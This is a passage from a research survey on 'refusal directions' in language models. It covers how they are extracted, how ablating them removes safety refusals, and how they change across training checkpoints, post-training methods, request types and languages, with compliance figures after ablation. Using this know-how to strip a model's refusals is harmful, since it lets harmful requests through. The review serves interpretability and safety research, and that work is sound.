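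Another explanation is that the base model refuses too rarely to give a good estimate of the refusal direction, since difference-in-means compares harmful requests with harmless ones, not refused requests with answered ones. Suppose, for illustration, that every harmful request moves the activations by 1 along a harmfulness axis, and every refusal moves them by 1 along a perpendicular refusal axis. Llama's base model refuses 21% of harmful and 1% of harmless requests, so its difference-in-means vector is (1, 0.20). The Instruct model's is (1, 0.98). The base vector has a cosine of only 0.20 with the refusal axis, and ablating it leaves 96% of the refusal signal. This would explain why the base vector fails in both the Instruct model and the base model.

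The example does not, however, reproduce the very low cosine that Du and colleagues found. Its two vectors have a cosine of 0.84 because they share the harmfulness part. Rare refusals would therefore have to combine with some other difference, such as the token position, to explain the result. Extracting the base direction only from harmful requests that the base model refused would directly test whether rare refusals contribute, but Du and colleagues don't describe filtering the requests this way.

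A shortage of prompts is a less likely cause, at least in chat models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* repeatedly sampled 32 refused harmful prompts and 32 answered harmless ones from the same category, and extracted a direction from each sample using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The average cosine similarity between these directions was 0.96 to 0.99, depending on the category. Du and colleagues used four times as many prompts, but nobody has published the same check for their base models.

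Prompt format may matter more. Du and colleagues gave Qwen's base model almost the same markup as its chat version, while the base versions of Llama and Gemma received improvised formats that ended in "assistant:". Forward ablation worked only in Qwen. This could be a coincidence, because Qwen also differs from the other two in size and pretraining data. Changing only the format and extracting the direction again would test this and would take little compute, but neither study reports doing it.

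Post-training may also add to what the model uses to refuse. The base direction might be only one part of what a chat model uses, enough to control the base model's weaker refusals but not the chat model's. Kissane and colleagues interpreted their Vicuna results this way, and the Gemma results fit this explanation too. These ablation results can't establish it unless the other explanations are ruled out.

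### One model through five checkpoints

Comparing a base model with a finished chat model leaves out the steps in between. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* follows OLMo 2 1B through five released checkpoints: the base model, the models after SFT, DPO and a first stage of reinforcement learning, and the final Instruct model. The reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, such as solutions to mathematics problems. At each checkpoint, the study extracts a refusal direction from 60 AdvBench prompts and measures how many refusals remain after ablating it.

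The base checkpoint refused few prompts, while all four later checkpoints refused nearly all of them. The SFT checkpoint had a working refusal direction, but ablating it removed substantially fewer refusals than ablation did at the three later checkpoints. The directions from SFT onward were still closely aligned with the final model's direction across layers, but the difference-in-means vectors grew longer after SFT.

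On this evidence, the largest change happens during SFT. Later training mostly preserves the direction, but the model becomes more dependent on it. The Tulu model showed a similar combination of almost complete refusal and a weak response to ablating its own direction. Two SFT models are not enough to establish a general pattern, and the OLMo stages differ in their data, objectives and number of updates, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the change.

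The study also measured the alignment between OLMo checkpoints by cosine similarity. It ablated each checkpoint's own direction and did not transfer directions between checkpoints. It extracted and tested each direction on the same prompts, which biases the results in favour of ablation. Ablation failed at the base checkpoint with a direction extracted this way, but a different extraction method might still find a refusal mechanism there.

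The study also tries to explain where the direction comes from. It trained the finished model for one very small step towards the first word of a refusal and measured how the activations moved. Steps towards refusals moved them along the refusal direction, while steps towards compliant answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. At layer 7, the main axis of the movement had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction. Refusal training therefore pushes activations partly along this direction in a model that already has it. The experiment did not replay the original training, so it is weaker evidence that such steps created the direction.

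### Different training methods on one base model

A developer who post-trains the same base model again may also use a different method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three methods on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B:

- ordinary SFT on example answers;
- reasoning-augmented SFT, in which the examples include a chain of reasoning about whether the request is safe;
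- ORPO, a form of preference training on pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that includes several kinds of attack, the attack success rate for Llama was 65.5% in the base model, 34.3% after SFT, 6.7% after reasoning-augmented SFT and 1.2% after ORPO.

In all three model families, each post-training method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. The SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the reasoning-augmented one. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions fell from about 0.8 in the middle layers to 0.72 in the late ones. By the earlier calculation, ablating one would leave between 36% and 48% of the other. Llama's directions were the most distinct, with the weakest convergence in the middle layers.

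The training data differed between methods, although Nguyen and colleagues describe the comparison as controlled. Both forms of SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts matched to BeaverTails. This difference can't explain their main pattern, because the refusal directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar than those from the two forms of SFT, which used the same prompts.

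The reasoning-augmented Gemma and Qwen models always write out their reasoning before they answer, which is a more serious complication. If the researchers read the direction at the end of the prompt, as is usual, these models were then about to start reasoning, whereas the others were about to refuse or comply. The low similarity might therefore reflect a delayed decision instead of a different mechanism. But Llama's reasoning-augmented model often answered harmful requests without visible reasoning, and its direction was also the one that differed from the rest.

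The best layer for an intervention also depended on the post-training method. In Gemma, the refusal direction was largest in layers 22 to 26 after reasoning-augmented SFT and in layers 27 to 31 after ordinary SFT. Adding the direction in those layers reduced successful attacks by 18.8 percentage points in the first model and by 8 in the second. Copying both the direction and the layer from one model to the other could therefore produce a weak result even if the direction transferred.

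Nguyen and colleagues steered each model only with its own directions, so they did not test whether a direction from one model works in another. Their results are also somewhat noisy. When they ran the same Gemma ORPO checkpoint twice under matched conditions, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

The starting point of training may explain why the OLMo and *Beyond Shallow Alignment* results differ. In OLMo, each stage continued from the previous one, and the refusal direction stayed nearly the same. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, every run started from the base model, and the directions diverged. If the starting point does matter, an update that continues from the old chat model should preserve more of the refusal direction than one that repeats post-training from the base model, but no experiment has yet compared the two on the same model.

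### More than one refusal direction

All of these comparisons take one direction from each model. Wollschläger and colleagues instead describe refusal as a "concept cone", the set of all vectors formed by adding a few basis directions with non-negative weights. Every vector in a refusal cone controls refusal, but two of them can be perpendicular. If researchers extracted one of these two from an old checkpoint and the other from a new one, they would measure a cosine of zero even though the cone had not changed.

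*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that the choice of prompts can produce such differences within a single model. It extracted directions for 11 kinds of request, including hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between the directions for two kinds was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Repeated extractions for the same kind agreed almost perfectly, so noise in the extraction does not explain these differences.

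With strong steering, adding any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones. Because Gemma refused nearly everything, its refusal rate is not much use for telling the directions apart.

The wording of the refusals still varied. A language model sorted Gemma's answers to 25 prompts per direction by the reason they gave. With the direction derived from questions that treat the model as a person, every refusal cited the model's own limits. With a general safety direction, every refusal cited harm or ethics. The difference was less clear in Llama 3 8B, where safety was the most common reason with both directions.

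The low cosine similarity between base and chat models' refusal directions may have another explanation. Some base models refuse by claiming that they are unable to help. If claimed inability and moral objection have different directions within one chat model, the base and chat directions could also differ because they represent different kinds of refusal. Extracting a direction for each kind of refusal from both models would test this.

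The 11 directions differed much more clearly under ablation than under addition. The study measured what share of refusals ablation removed on a pool of harmful requests covering all 11 kinds.

| Direction ablated | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range across the 11 single-category directions | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0.0–14.1% |
| One direction from a mixture of all categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

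A simple model explains why the mixture does much better. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a shared part and a separate part, and the separate parts are perpendicular to the shared part and to each other. If two categories' directions have a cosine of 0.5, the shared and separate parts are equally long. Each category's direction then has a squared cosine of 1/2 with the shared part, so ablating that direction leaves half of the shared part's squared length. Averaging all 11 directions keeps the shared part and shrinks the squared length of the rest to 1/11. The squared cosine rises to 11/12, so ablating the average leaves only about 8% of the shared part's squared length.

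In the study's sparse autoencoders, a small set of features recurs across categories, which also suggests a shared part. Many other features belong to only one or a few categories.

The ablation figures need some caution. Arditi and colleagues removed nearly all refusals of harmful requests from Llama 3 8B by ablating one direction, while the general safety direction in this study removed 14.1%. The wider range of requests probably explains part of the gap, and the extraction method may explain some of the rest. The study describes safety refusals as collapsing when the safety direction is ablated, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% removed in Gemma. The mixed direction also had an advantage, because its prompts came from the same categories as the test prompts.

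### The effect of varied refusal wording

How many directions a model uses may depend partly on how its training examples phrase refusals. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* tested this with a measure called stable rank. Take a table of numbers with one row per harmful request, where each row is the difference between that request's activation and the harmless average. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the table's singular values (the amounts of variation along its main axes, largest first), then

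stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

This measure equals 1 if all the differences lie along one line, and it rises as they spread over more directions. In OLMo's final model it was between about 1 and 3, which helps explain why one direction works so well there.

The same measure applies to the first words of the refusals in the training data, where it equals 1 divided by the share of the most common first word. The measure is 1 if every refusal begins with "I" and at least 4 if no first word accounts for more than a quarter of the refusals. The study hypothesizes that repeated first words push every harmful request in the same direction during training, leaving the model with a refusal mechanism that a single ablation can disable.

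To test this, the study fine-tuned OLMo's Instruct model to refuse 40 ordinary chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words. It compared the models at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied first words gave a higher stable rank and made ablation less effective. The largest drop in refusal rate from ablation at any point in training was 55 percentage points with 8 first words and 37.5 with 16.

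Ablation worked best for a short period around the point where the model first reached its highest refusal rate, and its effect weakened with further training. Two checkpoints from the same run can therefore respond differently to ablation even if their data and refusal rates are the same.

This small experiment used harmless questions and tested only one direction at a time. Spreading refusal over more directions might not stop someone who removes several of them, and the paper says that varied wording alone is unlikely to be a complete defence. The effect was weaker in an existing model. When the study grouped harmful prompts by the openings of their refusals in the training data, greater variety went with only slightly smaller effects on refusal. The model's own refusals were also much less varied than those in the data.

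A developer could make an old refusal direction less effective just by rewriting the refusals used in the next round of training. The old direction might still have high cosine similarity to the new one but capture less of what the new model uses to refuse, so ablating it would fail to suppress refusal.

A claim that a refusal direction transfers therefore has to specify which requests were used to extract it. A direction extracted from AdvBench may carry over to a new checkpoint while one extracted from requests for professional advice does not. A better test would extract directions for several kinds of request at both checkpoints, then compare how much each direction changes between checkpoints with how much the directions differ within one model. If the directions for the same kind of request have a cosine of 0.5 between checkpoints, they differ about as much as the directions for two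 kinds of refusal typically do in Gemma 2 9B.

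## Does a refusal direction found in one language work in others?

A refusal direction extracted from prompts in one language usually works in other languages, as long as the model reliably refuses harmful requests in the original language. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested 14 languages, provides the main evidence. Transfer between languages should be easier than transfer between checkpoints, because the model's weights stay the same and only the prompt changes.

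Wang and colleagues set out two hypotheses. The English-centric hypothesis is that a refusal direction learned from English prompts works in other languages. The stronger, universal hypothesis is that a direction learned from any language the model handles well works in all the others.

### The PolyRefuse dataset

To test these, they built PolyRefuse, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts in 14 languages. They used Google Translate to translate the English prompts that Arditi and colleagues had used into German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. Directions for different kinds of request can differ a lot within one model, but every language here has the same requests, so a low cosine between two languages' directions can't come from a different mix of topics.

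In each language, they first identified the words with which a model typically starts a refusal, such as "I" in English or "Ich" in German. They then gave each prompt a refusal score based on the first word of the answer:

refusal score = log P(refusal words) − log P(all other words)

The researchers dropped harmful prompts with a negative score, meaning the refusal words had less than half of the probability. This makes the comparison closer to one between refused and answered requests.

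Wang and colleagues sampled 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts per language from those that remained. They extracted the directions much as Arditi and colleagues had, and chose among the candidates by refusal score on held-out prompts. The test set had 572 harmful prompts per language. They translated the model's answers back into English and used WildGuard, an automatic safety classifier, to classify them as refusals or compliance.

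Before any intervention, compliance with harmful requests varied widely between languages. The table gives six of the 14.

| Model | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 10.0% | 11.9% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 21.0% | 14.9% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 4.5% | 3.1% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

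Wang and colleagues call a language safety-aligned if the model consistently refuses harmful requests in it, and they exclude Yoruba for failing this test. The label is fairly loose, because the three languages they use as safety-aligned sources, German, Thai and Chinese, all have compliance rates above 10% in Qwen, which they highlight as a sign of vulnerability.

### Ablating and adding directions across languages

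In the first experiment, they extracted the English direction and ablated it while models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families answered prompts in each of the 14 languages. Compliance rose substantially in every model and every safety-aligned language, including in Gemma 2 9B, which before ablation had refused almost every prompt in every language except Yoruba.

This supports the English-centric hypothesis. To test the universal hypothesis, they ablated directions extracted from German, Chinese and Thai prompts in the three models in the table. Ablating any one of these directions removed nearly all refusals in the other safety-aligned languages, with compliance approaching or exceeding 90%. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred to most languages, but those from Yoruba transferred poorly.

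The high starting compliance rates in some languages do not explain this. Llama complied with 29.2% of Korean requests before any intervention, so a rise to 90% would be about 86% of the largest possible increase, compared with about 90% in English.

The control experiments are more limited. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the English direction cut the refusal rate on English prompts from 99% to 2%, while the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell only from 68.5 to 68.0. For comparison, in English only, Wang and colleagues ablated two vectors that they call random, although both were difference-in-means candidates that they had rejected. One did not change the refusal rate. The other lowered it to 55%, but also cut the score on a science test from 52.4 to 32.8. General damage to the model can therefore remove many refusals, though in this case it removed far fewer than ablating the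 refusal direction did.

In the third experiment, they added directions from English, German and Thai instead of ablating them. Compliance fell close to zero in most languages, and with the English direction Gemma reached 0% in most of them. Gemma's result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because its compliance started below 8% in every language except Yoruba and had little room to fall. Llama is a better test in Japanese and Korean, where its compliance started at 25.0% and 29.2%.

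The addition results also cover only harmful requests, so a model that had begun to refuse everything would look like a success. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, pushed activations along an English refusal direction while Llama 3 8B answered prompts in six other languages. At the settings that produced the most refusals of harmful requests, the model also refused 96% to 100% of the harmless ones. In Mistral 7B, refusals of harmful requests in Igala, a Nigerian language, rose by 75 percentage points, while the model refused only 6% of harmless requests.

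### Why the directions transfer

According to Wang and colleagues, refusal directions transfer because they are roughly parallel across languages. The two-number example from earlier shows how this can be true even if the activations are far apart. The harmful average was (5, 5) and the harmless one was (2, 1), which gave r = (3, 4). Suppose that asking the same questions in German shifts every activation by (10, −3). The averages are now (15, 2) and (12, −2), but their difference is still (3, 4), because subtracting one average from the other cancels whatever the language adds to both.

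The two groups may also be closer together in German. If the harmful average were (13.5, 0), the difference would be (1.5, 2), which has the same direction but half the length. Ablating the English direction would still work, since ablation doesn't depend on length, but German requests would produce a weaker refusal signal. Wang and colleagues give roughly this explanation for why models comply with harmful requests more often outside English even though the refusal directions are parallel.

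Their main evidence that the directions are parallel is a set of heatmaps of cosine similarity. For each pair of languages, they compared the source language's refusal direction, extracted at one layer and token position, with the target language's difference-in-means vectors at every layer and every token position after the instruction. Similarity was consistently high near the extraction layer, peaking around layer 12 in Llama, layers 15 to 19 in Qwen and layers 19 to 23 in Gemma. A peak near that layer is more informative than high similarity everywhere, which might come from something unrelated to refusal. They also plotted the activations in two dimensions with arrows for the refusal directions, but they describe the arrows as illustrative, so these plots add little evidence.

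*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) examined Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning it sends each token through a few of many small subnetworks. Kompella and Mahajan paired each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one, translated the pairs into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, and extracted a harmfulness direction in each language. At layer 11 of 19, the cosine similarity was 0.90 between the English direction and the Indian-language directions, and 0.95 among the Indian-language directions.

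By the earlier 1 − c² calculation, ablating the English refusal direction would leave about 19% of the Hindi direction, and ablating the Tamil one would leave about 10%. Within English, the directions for two kinds of refusal typically had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6 in Gemma 2 9B. These figures come from different models, but they suggest that the language of a request affects the direction less than the kind of request does.

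### Shared concepts or hidden English?

Parallel directions fit earlier findings about multilingual models. Wang and colleagues cite research that found models represent some grammatical concepts the same way across very different languages. Negation seems to be another case. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) extracted negation directions from six models as they translated sentences, and found that the directions were nearly identical whatever the target language.

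Kompella and Mahajan found a similar pattern when they trained a classifier to identify the prompt's language from Sarvam's activations. The classifier was right 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, compared with 17% for guessing. The activations therefore contain the least information about language in the middle layers, which is also where the harmfulness directions are so similar.

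Refusal directions may transfer between languages because the middle layers hold concepts that belong to no particular language, or because those layers convert everything into something close to English. Wang and colleagues' experiments in German, Chinese and Thai can't distinguish between these explanations, though the team takes the results as support for universality. If a model converts German and Thai prompts into an English-like form before it decides whether to refuse, a direction extracted from German prompts is really an English direction and will also work in Thai.

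Sarvam looks more like the second case. When it responded to prompts in Indian languages, 90% to 95% of the characters in its written reasoning were plain Latin. By layer 9, its activations already pointed towards English words such as "unfortunately" and "harmful". But Sarvam writes out its reasoning before it answers, and models that answer directly may behave differently.

In Sarvam, the languages share a representation of harm that can trigger refusal, which matches the distinction Zhao and colleagues drew in English between harmfulness and refusal. The harmfulness direction was almost perpendicular to the direction separating refused from answered requests, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer. Adding the harmfulness direction throughout generation still made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, compared with about 13% for a random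 direction of the same size. It also made the model refuse 4% of harmless requests. Kompella and Mahajan don't describe using one language's direction in another, however, so their cosines between languages support transfer only indirectly.

High similarity between two languages' directions may not be enough for transfer. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) steered the sentiment of text in 11 languages and found that similarity alone did not predict whether steering worked. Vector length also mattered, because a long vector from a well-resourced language could make the output in a poorly resourced one collapse. Ablation avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the vector's length.

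### Translated prompts and automatic judges

PolyRefuse contains requests translated from English, which may differ from what a native speaker would write. To check the translations, Wang and colleagues translated the harmful test prompts back into English and scored how closely their meaning matched the originals. On a scale where 100 is identical, Dutch scored 91.4, Thai 81.6 and Yoruba 72.4. They list no scores for Japanese or Chinese, although Chinese is one of their three main source languages.

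Fluency is a separate problem, because a clumsy translation can still translate back well. In one published example, the English prompt is a command to create a social media campaign, while the German version is an infinitive phrase, roughly "to start a campaign". Such errors could distort the results in either direction. Prompts that keep English phrasing may make the languages look more alike than they are. Garbled prompts may obscure the harmful request and so make the model more likely to comply.

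Judging through translation adds further noise. WildGuard counts an answer as compliance if the model goes along with the request, even if the answer is harmless. After ablation, Gemma responded to the Korean version of the campaign prompt with a campaign for positive body image. Wang and colleagues say such cases are a fairly small share of the total.

*AnchorRep* (2026) used a refusal direction extracted from English to train Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to resist attacks. It then had people classify all 1,200 answers to 100 harmful prompts in English, Spanish and Chinese, because models often refuse non-English prompts in English, which makes automatic classifiers less reliable. Without the defence, Mistral gave harmful answers to 12% of the Spanish prompts, and the defence closed this gap. The result suggests that Wang and colleagues' finding isn't an artefact of WildGuard. However, it concerns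 a trained defence, which may work partly through other changes to the model.

All of these experiments used models with public weights, because outside researchers can't read or change the activations of closed models. It is therefore unknown whether the directions are as parallel in the leading commercial models, which may have had much more safety training outside English.

### Tests on other prompts and models

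In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5 14B with prompts machine-translated into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova found that how well a direction transferred depended on how reliably the model refuses in the language the direction came from.

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) used language models to write harmful requests directly in 12 European languages, with the same categories of crime and styles of attack in each. They compared Llama 3.1 chat models with versions from which another developer had removed the refusal direction. The table shows, for seven of the languages, the share of requests that received a harmful answer.

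| Language | 8B, original | 8B, direction removed | 70B, original | 70B, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 2.3% | 79.0% | 3.3% | 88.9% |
| English | 0.6% | 74.7% | 3.3% | 81.1% |
| Spanish | 2.9% | 73.5% | 1.0% | 76.2% |
| French | 1.6% | 49.7% | 0.9% | 55.1% |
| Latvian | 34.6% | 53.9% | 5.6% | 57.3% |
| Lithuanian | 15.4% | 41.9% | 4.9% | 50.4% |
| German | 0.7% | 26.2% | 0.4% | 49.8% |

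Removing the direction had an effect in every language, but the effect varied much more between languages than in PolyRefuse. Surprisingly, German had the lowest rate of harmful answers after the removal in both models, even though it is well-resourced and closely related to English, while Polish had the highest. Part of the difference from PolyRefuse must come from counting harmful answers instead of compliance, but that doesn't explain why German and Polish differ so much. The group also had no control over how the other developer extracted the direction, or from which language.

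The researchers then trained the altered models to refuse again. Training on English examples alone reduced the average rate of harmful answers across the 12 languages from 59.4% to 2.5% in the 8B model and from 67.9% to 5.1% in the 70B model, although the 70B model's rate in Slovenian was still 19.8%. Refusal therefore largely returned in the other languages too, as one would expect if the languages share a refusal mechanism. The study did not check whether the training restored the same direction.

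*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) used the prompts closest to natively written ones. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected machine translations of harmful questions, then rewrote them to fit local usage. In Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the cosine between the English refusal direction and each local language's direction was between −0.15 and 0.15, except for Swahili in Llama, where it was 0.46.

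The direction from corrected translations and the one from localised prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more in every case. But Oppong and colleagues subtracted the same harmless average from both harmful averages, so anything odd about that shared baseline makes the two directions look more alike. This weakens the evidence that translated prompts give much the same direction as native ones, which would remove one worry about PolyRefuse.

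The low cosines with English are consistent with the claim by Wang and colleagues, which covers only languages in which a model refuses reliably, and these models almost never refused in the four African languages. Oppong and colleagues also only measured the geometry, without ablating or adding directions, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

Faruna's results for Arabic conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who found that Arabic behaved like the other safety-aligned languages. Faruna reports that pushing activations along the English refusal direction made four models refuse fewer harmful requests in Arabic, no matter how strong the push. But the figures are hard to rely on. One table contradicts this claim by listing a gain of 21 percentage points for Arabic in Llama 3 8B, which would also put the refusal rate above 100%, since the unmodified model's rate is given as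 90%.

Even before any intervention, the two studies differ on how often Qwen2.5 7B refuses harmful Arabic prompts. Faruna reports 11%, while Wang and colleagues' figures imply about 84%. A gap that large probably comes from differences in the prompts, the generation settings or how the studies count refusals. Until someone runs both sets of prompts through one pipeline, the Arabic result is little more than a reason to check that language separately.

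Refusal steering also transfers between languages in a model that does not write from left to right. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied LLaDA 8B, which fills in masked words over several passes. Steering transferred between English and Chinese, the two main human languages in the model's pretraining data. Applying LLaDA's refusal direction to a conventional left-to-right model did not measurably change that model's refusal rates.

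## In which languages does the transfer fail, and why?

Transfer fails mostly when researchers extract the refusal direction from a language in which the model rarely refuses, such as Yoruba, Bashkir or Tajik. Transfer into these languages works better. In Gemma 2 9B, Wang and colleagues raised compliance with harmful Yoruba requests from 57% to 87% by ablating the English direction, and lowered it to 28% by adding that direction. The English direction therefore partly controls refusal in Yoruba, so it is puzzling that the unmodified model complied with 57% of those requests.

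### Poorly separated requests

Wang and colleagues attribute such compliance to the weaker refusal signal described earlier, because harmful and harmless requests are poorly separated outside English. They measure separation with the silhouette score. For one activation, let a be its average distance to the others in its own group, and b its average distance to those in the other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

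The silhouette score is the average of s over all activations. It is close to 1 when the two groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. If a typical activation is 3 units from its own group and 4 from the other, s is 0.25.

| Model | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
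| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

English has the highest score in all three models, as the explanation predicts, but Yoruba does not fit. In Llama, Yoruba scores well above German, although the model complies with harmful requests far more often in Yoruba than in German. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Yoruba's harmful activations being compact but poorly separated from the harmless ones. If they are right, the score can miss the separation it is supposed to measure.

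The silhouette score s also doesn't depend on scale. If every distance in Yoruba were half as large as in English, s would be the same, but harmful requests would move the activations only half as far along the refusal direction. A model that refuses only when this movement exceeds some threshold could then refuse in English and comply in Yoruba.

In the same paper, Wang and colleagues also measured position more directly. Harmful requests that the models had answered lay between the refused harmful requests and the harmless ones. The researchers took the difference between the averages for answered and refused harmful requests in six languages. Subtracting this vector made the models refuse at least 75% of the requests they had answered. Adding it made them answer 20% to 100% of those they had refused, depending on the model and language.

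### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only language in PolyRefuse with very little digital text and few language tools, so its results might not have applied to other such languages. Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian), and tested them on Qwen2.5 14B. Before any intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

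Ivanova then extracted a direction from English and from each of the three new languages, and ablated each direction in all four languages. Ablating the Bashkir direction left compliance at 72.2% in Bashkir and 84.6% in Tajik. Both rates were lower than before the ablation, so they don't show successful transfer. The normalised effect, which Du and colleagues used for truthfulness, accounts for the starting rate. For compliance rates it is (after − before) / (1 − before), the share of the original refusals that the ablation removed.

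Ablating the English direction in Belarusian reduced the refusal rate from 75.3% to 0.2%, a fractional reduction of (0.998 − 0.247) / (1 − 0.247), or more than 0.99. For the Bashkir direction in Bashkir, the same calculation gives (0.722 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879), or about −1.30. The result is negative because the refusal rate rose after the ablation, from 12.1% to 27.8%.

The table shows the compliance rate after each ablation, with the normalised effect in brackets.

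| Source of the direction | Tested in English | Tested in Belarusian | Tested in Bashkir | Tested in Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.25) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

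Raw compliance rates would have been misleading here. The Belarusian direction removed nearly all refusals in English and the Tajik direction removed none in Tajik, yet the compliance rates were almost the same, at 93.2% and 92.0%.

The correction magnifies noise when few refusals remain. In Tajik, a change of one percentage point in compliance changes the normalised effect by 0.125. By Ivanova's 95% confidence intervals, the effect of the Belarusian direction in Bashkir could be between about −0.08 and 0.35, so it may be zero. The Bashkir direction's effect in Bashkir stays below about −0.97 across its interval. These ranges don't include the uncertainty in the starting rates.

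Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably change refusal in any of the languages. That is too strong for Tajik, because ablating its direction removed 63% of refusals in Belarusian and 30% in English. The Tajik direction may contain part of the true refusal direction, or ablating it may have disrupted the model. Only a random-direction control could distinguish these explanations, and Ivanova reports none.

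Adding the English direction lowered compliance from 0.24 to 0.01 in Belarusian, from 0.88 to 0.41 in Bashkir and from 0.92 to 0.43 in Tajik. Compliance cannot fall below zero, so it is fairer to compare these drops as shares of the starting rate, which are 96% in Belarusian and 53% in both Bashkir and Tajik. In Gemma, adding the English direction also removed about half of the compliance in Yoruba.

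### Is the harm signal missing or too weak?

High compliance with harmful requests in a language could mean that the model doesn't recognise them as harmful, or that it does but the signal is too weak to trigger refusal. Suppose a model refuses when the component along the refusal direction exceeds 6, and harmful requests in English score about 10 and harmless ones about 2. If harmful requests in Tajik score 5 and harmless ones 1, a probe can separate them perfectly, but the model answers both. Lowering the threshold would fix that. If both groups are scattered between 1 and 5, no threshold would separate them.

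Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that transfer fails because the signal is weak. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and extracted one direction from the ten with the most web text. Across three models, the refusal rate for harmful requests was 87.9% in those ten languages and 43.9% in the six with the least text. The direction still separated harmful from harmless requests in the six, mostly with an AUROC above 0.85, but the requests scored lower along it. Adding the direction restored many refusals, and in Qwen2.5 7B, languages with less text needed more of it. The partial effect in Bashkir and Tajik may therefore reflect adding too little of the direction, as well as a poor match between the direction and those languages.

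They also used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language to set a threshold, then added the direction to requests above it and ablated it in the rest. The average gap between the refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests rose from 34 to 54.5 percentage points. Of the harmful requests that Gemma still answered, 94% fell below the threshold. But 68% of those that Qwen answered were above it and had the direction added, so a weak signal can't be the whole explanation in Qwen.

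Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, object that the harmless requests in such tests are too easy to tell apart from harmful ones. They trained probes on English activations and applied them to nine other languages. With ordinary harmless instructions, the probes on Qwen2.5 7B had an AUROC of at least 0.977 in every language. With XSTest, whose safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, the AUROC was 0.993 in French but fell to 0.79 in Swahili and Telugu and to 0.56 in Amharic, little better than chance. The pattern was similar in Aya Expanse 8B.

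Their comparison changed both the prompts and the layer, because they used the layer where the English probe did best, which was layer 13 of 28 for the easy set and layer 23 for the hard set. Late layers can carry much more information about the prompt's language, as they did in Sarvam, and that alone could make a probe trained on English transfer worse there. The paper also describes the hard set confusingly, calling the harmful prompts "safe requests" at one point.

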